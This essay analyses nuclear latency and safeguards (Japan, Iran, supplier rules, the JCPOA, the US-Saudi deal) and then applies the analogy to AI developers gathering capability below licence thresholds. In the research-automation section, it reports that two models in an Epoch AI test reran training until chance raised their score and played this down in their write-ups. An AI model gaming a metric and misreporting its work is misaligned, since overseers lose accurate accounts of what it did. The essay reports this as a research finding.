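Japanese officials have said that latency protects their country. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, said it had "very great defensive deterrent functions", and Shigeru Ishiba called it a tacit deterrent. According to Fuhrmann, an unnamed defence ministry official said that if a North Korean missile hit Japanese soil, even without a nuclear warhead, Japan would probably start building nuclear weapons.

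As vice president, Joe Biden used Japan's latency to press China for help with North Korea. He told the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if Beijing did not help restrain North Korea. This was an exaggeration, since even the shortest well-known estimate is six months. Because Biden was asking China to act, his warning was closer to the bargaining that Volpe describes than to deterrence. Fuhrmann, who recounts the exchange, gives no evidence that it changed Chinese policy.

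He nevertheless considers Japan's prospects of deterring China and North Korea strong. The evidence comes mainly from Japan and shows that some Japanese officials believe in latent deterrence. Showing that it works would require evidence that leaders in Beijing or Pyongyang had held back because of it. Ford writes only that he hopes Japan's plutonium and longer-range missiles make Xi more cautious. Throughout the time Japan has had sensitive plants, the United States has also promised to defend it, so American protection alone could explain the absence of an attack.

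China has publicly complained about the stockpile, as the Indian news channel WION reported in August 2026 (reposted by nuclear-news as *China Sounds Nuclear Alarm Over Japan's 44-Tonne Plutonium Stockpile*, 2026). The complaint fits Fuhrmann's condition that opponents must know about a state's capability. But it is weak evidence of deterrence, because China could make the same complaint simply to embarrass Japan while Tokyo reviews its non-nuclear principles. If Chinese leaders do think Japan might build a bomb, they might strengthen their own forces, which would leave Japan worse off.

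Japan may also gain influence over the United States, if Washington protects Japan partly to stop it from building a bomb. That influence lasts only while Washington objects to a Japanese bomb. Fuhrmann notes that Donald Trump has endorsed Japan having its own nuclear weapons, and says the threat to build them would "completely lose its bite" if that became American policy. Japan's latency might therefore be more useful against its rivals than with its main ally.

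*Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark 2022) examines how latency affects American offers of cooperation. Whitlark and Mehta summarise the research as showing that Washington is more likely to cooperate with latent states whose programmes are open. They say that Japan, for example, received significant military and economic help after 1972 because it kept its programme open and civilian. The general finding is plausible, since an open programme is less alarming than a secret one. But Japan was an important American ally long before 1972, so it is a poor case for separating the effect of latency from that of the alliance.

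### Why latency did not protect Iran

A database by Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps lists 18 cases from 1942 to 2000 in which a state seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another site in Syria in 2007, each time before the rival had a large fuel-cycle programme.

Fuhrmann argued that states with working enrichment or reprocessing plants are harder to attack. By that stage they usually have many sites, they may have hidden some, and bombing plants that contain nuclear material could spread contamination. Iran seemed to fit this description well, with several known sites and an enrichment plant at Fordow about 300 feet under a mountain.

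Iran also had a long record of concealment. Its enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002. The United States revealed the Fordow plant in 2009, after knowing about it for three years. There is strong evidence that Iran had a weapons programme in the late 1980s and 1990s, and researchers still disagree about what its leaders wanted after 2003. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment for a time, but Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, and Iran then moved closer to a bomb.

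Latency may have helped to protect Iran for a while. Ford wrote in December 2024 that President Biden was at least somewhat deterred by how close Iran was to a weapon, and had opposed an Israeli strike on its nuclear sites partly for that reason. In April 2025, Fuhrmann thought Iran could still deter an attack if it persuaded its enemies that enough of its programme would survive. He also warned that an attack was more likely because some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build a bomb.

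Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States then joined in, bombing Natanz, Fordow and a nuclear site at Isfahan. Deterrence failed even though Iran had many of the advantages that Fuhrmann expected to make such an attack unattractive.

His theory can still explain the result, because it predicts that a state is in danger if others think it is racing to a bomb. But it is unclear whether Iran met his definition of an unrestrained programme, which requires a firm decision by its leaders. If researchers classify Iran as unrestrained because its enemies attacked it, the attack cannot count as a test of the theory. Mehta and Whitlark's prediction has held up better. After the 2015 deal, they predicted that latency was more likely to harm Iran's economy and security than to help them, and this prediction did not depend on a judgement about Iran's intentions.

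A year after the bombing, the IAEA still could not account for Iran's enriched uranium. People who know how to build the destroyed machines can replace them, and Fuhrmann estimated that a country with that knowledge could rebuild its sites in a few years. The bombing may therefore have reduced Iran's capability while making outsiders less certain about it. That uncertainty gives Iran more scope for deterrence by doubt, but it could also give its enemies another reason to attack.

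How close a state is to a bomb does not determine how others treat it. Japan has enough separated plutonium at home for hundreds of weapons, and no state has bombed it for that. Japan's restraint is one possible reason, but it also has an American alliance, a good inspection record and no history of hiding plants from the IAEA. Ford puts more weight on how a government behaves in its region. He says hardly anyone worries about Germany's share in the enrichment company Urenco, partly because Germany is not a source of instability. We cannot tell which difference matters most by comparing two countries that differ in so many ways.

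Other governments also have to consider what happens if more states acquire latency, as Japan and Iran have. Fuhrmann thinks latency is on balance good for nonproliferation, because a worried government can gain some influence from it without building a bomb. Whitlark and Mehta worry more that the apparent benefits will attract others. In 2019 they wrote that Saudi Arabia was already talking about acquiring latency to balance Iran, and warned that such competition could turn into an arms race.

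## Nuclear restraints that go further than safeguards

Safeguards allow a state to own the plants and material that give it nuclear latency. Governments worried about this have tried to limit both directly, and the first plan to do so is older than the IAEA.

### International ownership

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy for controlling atomic energy. A panel of consultants developed most of it. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, chaired the panel, and its leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Their plan, published that March, is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

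The consultants did not believe that a ban on bombs could depend on "inspection and similar police-like methods". If governments ran their own plants, inspectors would have to catch small diversions from large flows of material, and each government would want more plants in case its rivals cheated. The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control all dangerous operations, including uranium mines and the plants that make fissile material. Governments and companies could do safer work under licence, such as research with small reactors.

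This would have made the inspectors' job much simpler. A government with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever it said the plant was for, so inspectors would need only to find it. A government could still seize one of the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants wanted to spread the plants among many countries, so that a seizure would be obvious and would not give one country a monopoly. (They also hoped to "denature" plutonium so that reactors could use it but bomb makers could not, an idea that looks much weaker since the American test with reactor-grade material in 1962.)

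Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on the bombs first. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Moscow. Robichaud's Asterisk article quotes Gromyko's later statement that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. The failure shows how hard it is to get rivals to hand over their plants when one has the weapon and the other is racing to build it, but it is poor evidence about whether international ownership would work once they had agreed to it.

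Smaller groups of countries have since shared plants. Thirteen European states ran the Eurochemic reprocessing plant in Belgium from 1966 to 1974. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, which led to the enrichment company Urenco. A government would find it harder to misuse a shared plant without the others noticing.

But sharing a plant can also spread the knowledge needed to build another. Eurochemic trained engineers from countries that wanted their own reprocessing plants. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and his smuggling network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Eurodif, a French enrichment company, avoided this problem by giving foreign investors a share of the fuel but no access to the technology. Iran bought into Eurodif before the 1979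 revolution but never received any enriched uranium, and has since cited this as a reason not to depend on foreign plants.

ElBaradei revived the idea of international control in 2003, when he proposed restricting enrichment and reprocessing to plants under multinational control. An IAEA expert group studied the options, and the agency eventually opened a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails. The reserve weakens one argument for building a national enrichment plant, but no country has given up a plant because of it.

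### Limits imposed by suppliers

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which publishes common rules for nuclear trade. The rules are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

From 1978, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines asked exporters to "exercise restraint" over enrichment and reprocessing technology but gave few specific conditions. After A.Q. Khan's network was exposed, President George W. Bush urged the group to ban exporting this technology to any country that did not already have it. *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs 2011) reports that virtually all the other members objected. The United States dropped the idea in 2008, and in 2011 the group agreed on a list of conditions instead.

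The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) contains that year's edition of the rules. A buyer must belong to the NPT and comply with it, have no serious unresolved safeguards breach, and accept permanent safeguards on what it buys. For enrichment plants, suppliers should also seek a binding promise not to enrich uranium above 20%, and build the plant to make exceeding that limit as difficult as practicable. They should supply established technology, such as centrifuges, on terms that prevent copying. Specialists call this a "black box" arrangement because the buyer gets the output without learning how to make the machines. Suppliers should also encourage foreign or multinational participation as an alternative to a purely national plant.

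An earlier draft would have had exporters also judge whether the buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for wanting the technology, in other words whether the buyer needed it. The group removed this test after Turkey objected that it was subjective. Hibbs thinks the removal made no practical difference, since exporters may still consider any factor they like. It does matter for fairness, though, because a country that fails a published test knows why it was refused.

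Hibbs reports that, since 1978, members have willingly transferred this technology in very few cases, mostly to states that already had some. That is a good record, but export rules can't stop a country from developing centrifuges itself or buying stolen designs, and they do nothing about plants that already exist.

A supplier can ask for more than safeguards in a bilateral agreement. The United States must conclude a "123 agreement", named after a section of its Atomic Energy Act, before it exports reactors or fuel. The agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), in force since December 2009, forbids the UAE to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. The UAE had already announced that it would do neither. It now runs four South Korean reactors on imported fuel and gets about a quarter of its electricity from them, so a country can have a large nuclear power programme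 without enrichment or reprocessing plants.

Supporters call these terms the "gold standard", but few countries have accepted them. Taiwan did in 2014, but Jordan refused, and Vietnam said only that it intended to buy its fuel on the market. Under its agreement, the UAE can ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country better terms.

### Consent to reprocessing

A fuel supplier can keep some control after the sale. Under the 1968 agreement between the United States and Japan, Japan could reprocess American-supplied fuel only after both governments had determined that safeguards would be effective. This gave the United States a veto over reprocessing most of Japan's fuel.

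President Jimmy Carter used it in 1977. That April he put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and asked other countries to reconsider their own plans, just as Japan was about to start its new plant at Tokai. Japanese leaders replied that the country's energy supply depended on it. In September the two governments agreed that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years, and that Japan would put off building a plant to turn Tokai's output into pure plutonium oxide.

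When Japan did build a conversion plant, it used a process that mixes the plutonium with an equal amount of uranium. The American veto is therefore one reason why Japan's domestic stock is mostly MOX. But the IAEA's planning figure for turning either plutonium oxide or fresh MOX into weapon parts is the same, one to three weeks, so the mixing probably added little to Japan's breakout time.

Repeated negotiations over Tokai annoyed both sides, and the 1988 agreement replaced them with advance consent. For thirty years Japan could reprocess American-origin fuel at listed plants without asking each time. Members of Congress who opposed the agreement could not block it, partly because Japan had a good nonproliferation record, but they forced the Reagan administration to drop a plan to fly plutonium from Europe to Japan. The United States kept the right to suspend its consent in exceptional cases,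 such as a serious increase in the risk of proliferation.

Advance consent gave Japan the certainty it needed to invest in a plant like Rokkasho, but Washington lost most of its everyday influence. A government that must approve each batch can easily object to a growing stockpile. Once it has approved them all in advance, it has to threaten to suspend consent for a major ally, which the United States has never done. The agreement has continued automatically since its first term ended in July 2018, and either side can now end it with six months' notice.

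### Japan's rule against surplus plutonium

Since the early 1990s, Japan has also had a self-imposed policy of holding no plutonium without a specified purpose. The policy was supposed to prevent a surplus, but Japan's stock more than quadrupled under it. Japan owned about 11 tonnes, including the material in Europe, when the government first published its accounts, and almost 48 tonnes by the end of 2015.

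The rule allowed this because it required the plutonium to have a purpose but set no deadline for using it. The utilities intended to burn all of it as MOX fuel, so it had a purpose even when the reactors were shut.

In July 2018, two weeks after the American agreement passed its thirty-year mark, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission adopted stricter Basic Principles. Japanese newspapers had reported that Washington wanted the plutonium stock to come down. The new principles commit Japan to reducing it. Under them, the government should approve only as much reprocessing as the country needs for MOX fuel, and operators must balance supply with demand and publish their plans each year.

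Japan's plutonium stock fell from about 47.3 tonnes at the end of 2017 to 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, or roughly 6% in eight years. Radioactive decay accounts for a little of the fall; the commission put it at about 0.05 tonnes for the most recent year it corrected. Reactors used most of the rest. Rokkasho produced nothing because it was not finished, so no one has yet had to forgo reprocessing because of the principles.

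That will change if Rokkasho opens. In its March 2026 review, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission treated the forecast rise to 45.0 tonnes as a temporary effect of the four-year delay before recovered plutonium reaches a power station. It wrote that it was important to show the prospect of a later decrease, and asked the companies to align Rokkasho's planned output for fiscal 2027 with their plans for using plutonium. This is a reasonable way to manage production, but "temporary" has no deadline, so a government could keep to the principles for years while its stock grew.

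A version with a numerical limit would be much stricter. If Japan could hold only four years' supply for the four reactors that now burn MOX, which together use 2.1 tonnes of plutonium a year at their full rate, the limit would be 8.4 tonnes, less than a fifth of what it owns. Rokkasho could not start until Japan had used or disposed of about 36 tonnes.

### Moving material abroad

The most direct way to reduce a stock is to send some of it away. In 2014 Japan and the United States announced that Japan would give up the plutonium and highly enriched uranium at the Fast Critical Assembly, a research reactor in Tokai for testing fast-reactor designs. Two armed British ships collected the 331 kg of plutonium in March 2016 and delivered it to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Britain and the United States had originally supplied most of it.

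This was less than 1% of Japan's plutonium, but it was far more useful for weapons than most of the rest. Much of it was weapon-grade, and it could have been made into a bomb core without the work that MOX requires. The 2006 Japanese study's objection to power-reactor plutonium, that it was unsuitable for weapons, would not have applied to this material. By the IAEA's planning figure, it was enough for 41 bombs.

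Japan's Cabinet Office still lists 113 kg of plutonium at critical assemblies and other research facilities. About 81% of it is fissile, compared with 67% of the whole domestic stock. Removing more of it could therefore lengthen Japan's breakout time more than burning several times as much reactor plutonium.

Britain has offered to take ownership of foreign plutonium stored there if the owners pay. Japan could use this offer to remove 21.7 tonnes from its accounts without moving any material. This would halve Japan's total but would barely change how quickly it could build a bomb, because the plutonium in Britain is already out of its reach.

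Removal is a stronger restraint than a promise because it is hard to reverse. But the owner has to agree, and Japan probably agreed to this shipment easily because its fuel-cycle plans did not depend on the material. Japan has never offered to send away the plutonium at Rokkasho.

### The Iran deal and the one-year breakout time

The 2015 agreement with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is the clearest case of governments choosing a breakout time and then working out which limits would produce it. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. At the time, American officials estimated that Iran could make enough uranium for a bomb in two to three months, and they wanted to extend that to at least a year.

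For ten years Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, out of the roughly 19,000 it had installed. For fifteen years it could not enrich beyond 3.67% or hold more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to that level. It sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. It also removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete to close the plutonium route to a weapon.

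These limits depended on one another, as a rough calculation shows. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The IAEA's planning figure for a bomb's worth of uranium is about 28 kg enriched to 90%. If each old centrifuge does 0.9 SWU a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550.

| Starting material | Work needed (SWU) | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,400 | 14 months |
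| The permitted 300 kg at 3.67%, then natural uranium | 4,400 | 12 months |
| As much 3.67% uranium as needed | 1,500 | 4 months |
| As much 20% uranium as needed | 290 | 3 weeks |
| As much 60% uranium as needed | 60 | 5 days |

(The exact figures depend on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste. They exclude the time needed to rearrange the machines and to build the bomb.)

Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, when the operator has to remove the most uranium-238. A limit on centrifuges alone would therefore have failed, because Iran could have lawfully built up a large stock of reactor-grade uranium and cut its breakout time to four months. Some outside analysts thought the breakout time was below a year even with all the limits, because Iran could have reinstalled the surplus centrifuges it had stored under IAEA monitoring.

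The deal also extended inspections to places that safeguards had not normally covered, such as workshops making centrifuge parts and mills processing uranium ore. Iran would therefore have had to hide a whole supply chain to build a secret plant.

The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected, among other things, to the expiry dates, after which Iran could lawfully have built a much larger enrichment industry. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in 2019. It enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, and between those steps it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. When Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine bombs on the assumptions above. Britain, France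 and Germany then used a clause in the deal to bring back UN sanctions that September.

The limits held while both sides kept to the deal, and most of the other measures achieved less against a determined hedger. But Iran kept its machines and engineers, so it could reverse the effect within a few years. Fuhrmann argued in his April 2025 article that Iran would probably never agree to give up enrichment permanently, and that a new deal would have to leave it some capacity. If he is right, harder bargaining could not have prevented this weakness.

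### The fairness objection

Article IV of the NPT protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. Restrictions on plants also divide the countries without nuclear weapons, because Japan and Germany may enrich uranium while the UAE has had to promise not to.

Developing countries have made this complaint for decades. According to Hibbs, they object that the Nuclear Suppliers Group contradicts Article IV, which also calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment and information. Iran has used the argument for its own purposes, but South Africa and Turkey raised similar concerns inside the group. The group acknowledged the problem in its 2011 rules, which state that the special limits on enrichment may not override the rights of countries that meet the conditions.

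South Korea perhaps has the strongest case that it is treated unequally. Like Japan, it is an American ally with a large nuclear industry, and the IAEA gives it the broader conclusion. But its 2015 agreement with Washington doesn't give it the advance consent Japan has, so it must get American agreement before it enriches American-supplied uranium or reprocesses the spent fuel. Fuhrmann notes that its enrichment and reprocessing work has stayed at laboratory scale, and that it can't currently make enough fissile material for a bomb.

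Washington treats Japan and South Korea differently partly because of timing, since Japan had nearly finished its Tokai reprocessing plant before American policy hardened. But South Korea also had a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, and it dropped plans to buy a French reprocessing plant only under American pressure. In 2004 it admitted to small undeclared experiments with enrichment and plutonium, and polls now regularly find that about 70% of South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons. Washington therefore has grounds for the different treatment, though a South Korean could reply that Japan's foreign ministry was also considering the weapons option in 1969.

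After Trump and President Lee Jae Myung reached an understanding in October 2025, the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, reports that formal negotiations on the summit's agreements began on 2 June 2026. By mid-July, the talks on enrichment and reprocessing were in difficulty and moving much more slowly than expected, according to the South Korean news agency Newspim.

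Later that month the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, which has no nuclear power stations. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) calls the Saudi terms inconsistent with American policy towards Seoul. Sheikh makes the same comparison in *What Washington's Nuclear Gamble with Saudi Means*, noting that Washington had for years cited the gold standard when turning down South Korean requests.

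The Saudi agreement does not meet that standard. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), it opens a path to enrichment up to 20% and does not require an Additional Protocol. The association, a Washington group that opposes the deal, adds that Saudi officials have threatened to match any Iranian nuclear weapon. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If they find that it does, an American company might build and run the plant.

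A separate agreement provides for extra inspections, but only at sites where the two countries work together. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) points out that IAEA inspectors would have no guaranteed access to undeclared sites, or to centrifuge research that did not involve uranium. The second gap matters more for latency because Saudi engineers could lawfully learn to build centrifuges without inspectors being able to watch.

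Parts of the plan fit the suppliers' rules. The 20% limit matches theirs, and they encourage foreign participation in place of a purely national plant. The plan fits less well on the Additional Protocol. The rules accept other safeguards arrangements "pending this", but the group adopted that wording mainly to accommodate Brazil and Argentina, and it hardly fits a government that has refused the Protocol. As the table shows, a large stock of uranium enriched to 20% would also put even a fairly small plant only weeks from producing enough for a bomb.

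The White House says the deal is purely civilian and will benefit American industry. The best argument for the deal is probably that it would give the United States influence over a programme that Saudi Arabia might otherwise build with another supplier. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) takes a middle position, as its title suggests.

Trump sent the agreement to Congress in August. On 1 December two Democratic senators said they expected a vote within days on a resolution to block it, but The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) called the resolution unlikely to pass both houses. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, predicted that the agreement would enter into force later in December. Democrats take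 control of Congress in January and could still make the agreement difficult to carry out. Trump also insists that Saudi Arabia must first establish normal relations with Israel, a condition that is not in the agreement.

### Rules that could apply to everyone

A limit need not name the countries it applies to, which is one reply to the fairness objection. Governments could agree that no country may enrich or reprocess more than it needs for reactors already running, or that every enrichment and reprocessing plant must have several owners. Japan and Saudi Arabia would then face the same test, even if the results differed.

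A need test would change current policy substantially. South Korea, with more than twenty power reactors, would have a serious case for enriching uranium, while Saudi Arabia would have no case until it had built power reactors. Neither Japan nor South Korea could easily justify more reprocessing, because Japan already has a stock of plutonium and South Korea has no reactors that burn MOX. Washington has instead offered Saudi Arabia a path to enrichment while its slow talks with Seoul continue.

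Someone would still have to decide what counts as need. The Saudi study of commercial viability is a kind of need test, but both governments carrying it out want the deal. A country could also build reactors partly to qualify for an enrichment plant. A formula based on recent fuel use would leave less room for this than one based on forecasts, and the forecasts of Japan's utilities have been unreliable.

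Shared ownership avoids the argument about need, but the partners must still decide where to put the plant. The host country could seize it, as Acheson's consultants recognised, and the Arms Control Association raises the same worry about Saudi Arabia. Black-box equipment would help, because a government that seized the plant might not be able to repair or copy the equipment. Partners would also need a reliable right to the fuel, or they would have the same grievance Iran had over Eurodif.

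The harder problem is getting countries that already have plants to accept the rule. Bush's proposed ban would have exempted them, which is why it looked unfair. In 2005 ElBaradei suggested a five-year pause on new enrichment and reprocessing plants everywhere. Japan objected that Rokkasho, then about to begin trial runs, should not count as new.

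## What an AI developer could accumulate below a prohibited threshold

If a licence forbids only crossing a threshold, a licensed AI developer could probably gather most of what it needs to cross it without breaking any rule. The developer could even get closer to its threshold than Japan is to a nuclear weapon. Japan would still have to learn how to build a warhead, but a developer that trains models just under a limit already does the same kind of work, with the same staff and equipment, as one that trains models just over it.

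How much an AI developer could accumulate below a prohibited threshold depends partly on what the threshold measures. A compute threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, while a capability threshold limits what the finished model can do. Compute is easier to check, but according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, estimates normally cover only the final run of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large and varied data. They leave out earlier test runs and later improvements. Under the European Union's AI Act, the count also includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Under the narrower count, a developer could stop pre-training just below the limit and keep improving the model indefinitely.

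### What an inspector could count

Chips and data centres are the easiest part to inspect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that outsiders could verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and running finished models. Meters on the power supply and the links between chips could help but would not reveal what the chips were computing.

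A chip count is also a poor guide to what the owner could do with the chips next. Chips that now serve customers can be switched to training, so a limit on training leaves a compute overhang. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example of how easily computing power can be reassigned. In August 2026 the company tightened security around Astra, its newest class of models, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking skills. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. Those figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

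A developer could also hold a model just under the limit. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Inspectors could register each model and check its training records. But nuclear accounting works because removing plutonium from a store reduces the amount left there. Copying a file of weights leaves the original intact, so inspectors could not detect the copy by measuring what remained.

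Unpublished methods are even harder to see, because an inspector could read a developer's code without recognising which few lines made training more efficient. The law journal article cites research that better algorithms contribute as much as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by the AI developer Anthropic that improvements after pre-training add a further threefold efficiency gain each year. If both rates held, a developer that never increased its training compute would still gain the equivalent of 7.5 times as much each year. Developers had been increasing the compute itself more slowly, by four to five times a year.

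The calculation is rough, because most of the post-training improvements that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* examined date from 2022 and 2023, and because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, so a cap might slow those gains too. Even if the true figure were half as large, a fixed limit on FLOP would permit much more capable models after a few years. A limit on effective compute would adjust for this, but only if inspectors knew how good the developer's methods were.

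Training data fall in between. The UN board thinks outsiders could verify where data came from, and an inspector could measure the quantity. Quality is harder to judge, and a developer can use its own models to generate more data. An inspector could easily count staff but would find it harder to assess what they know. A power company that employed a warhead designer would look suspicious, but an AI developer needs the same specialists for permitted and prohibited models, so employing them would not raise suspicion.

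The last component is AI that does research. Inspectors could ask for the running time of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), the number of experiments and the share of code that AI writes. OpenAI already measures such things, but warns that their relationship to research progress is uncertain.

| What the developer gathers | Closest nuclear counterpart | Where the match fails |
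|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Chips have many ordinary uses, and the owner can switch between them quickly |
| Weights just under the limit | Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place |
| Unpublished methods | Centrifuge and warhead designs | Better methods also raise the value of the chips and models the developer already has |
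| Training data | Uranium for enrichment | Training does not use data up, and models can generate more |
| Skilled staff | Reprocessing and weapons engineers | The same people do permitted and prohibited work |
| AI that does research | None | Stored nuclear material cannot design a better plant |

### What developers already hold

AI companies are not working under a licence of this kind, but their own accounts from 2026 show most of these components building up.

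Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

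By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct most of the work. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

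Google's statements are harder to interpret. In October, its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although Google had automated some parts. In November, the head of its AI laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have improved some parts of the work without speeding up the whole, or the situation may have changed between the two statements. An inspector with only these statements could not tell how much faster Google was progressing.

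Developers also have models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos Preview before its release, and OpenAI was running experiments on Astra models that summer while still preparing them for deployment. In June 2026 a US export-control directive kept Anthropic's Fable 5 from the public, and OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners", as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. A regulator that judged a developer by its public products would therefore be relying on an incomplete and sometimes outdated list.

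### How good the models are at research

Besides writing code and running experiments, research requires deciding which experiments are worth the computing time and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. On eight unpublished problems in AI development, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

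Models were scored by how much computing time they saved. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model reached it in 20, the model had a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier for the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Two licensees with identical data centres could therefore progress at very different speeds, and a count of their chips would not explain the difference.

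There are good reasons to be cautious about the trend. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the time they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. The problems also gave the models a clear score to aim at, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the human experts had not faced the harder version. But a similar drop would leave Opus 5.5 roughly level with the experts.

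In a harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new method for improving a trained model. It compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older work. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they played this down or left it out in their write-ups. Two newer models that probably knew the human method also failed to match it.

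These results conflict less than they seem to. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models could improve a score on a fixed problem, while Epoch AI asked for a new idea as good as one that had already worked for human researchers. Epoch AI's account also did not include Opus 5.5. Like Epoch AI, Jaffe and Sherburn found no inventions. None of the 540 final model submissions they classified by originality contained a structural component that was new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so this result does not distinguish the models from people.

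Choosing what to study may be harder for AI than choosing the next experiment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human experts.

Anthropic argues that this weakness matters less than it appears, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a developer could get a long way towards a threshold with models that produce no original ideas, though it would still depend on its human researchers if crossing the threshold required a new approach. The measurements support the narrower conclusion that permitted models can already get more out of a fixed supply of computing power on well-defined problems.

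### Why a test can understate a model

A capability threshold would be less narrow than a FLOP count, but inspectors would have to measure what a model can do, and the result depends on how they run it. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can improve a model with far less computing than pre-training took. Developers can also improve results without changing the weights. They can write better prompts, let the model reason for longer, give it tools such as a web browser, or build a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that manages the model's memory, tools and successive attempts.

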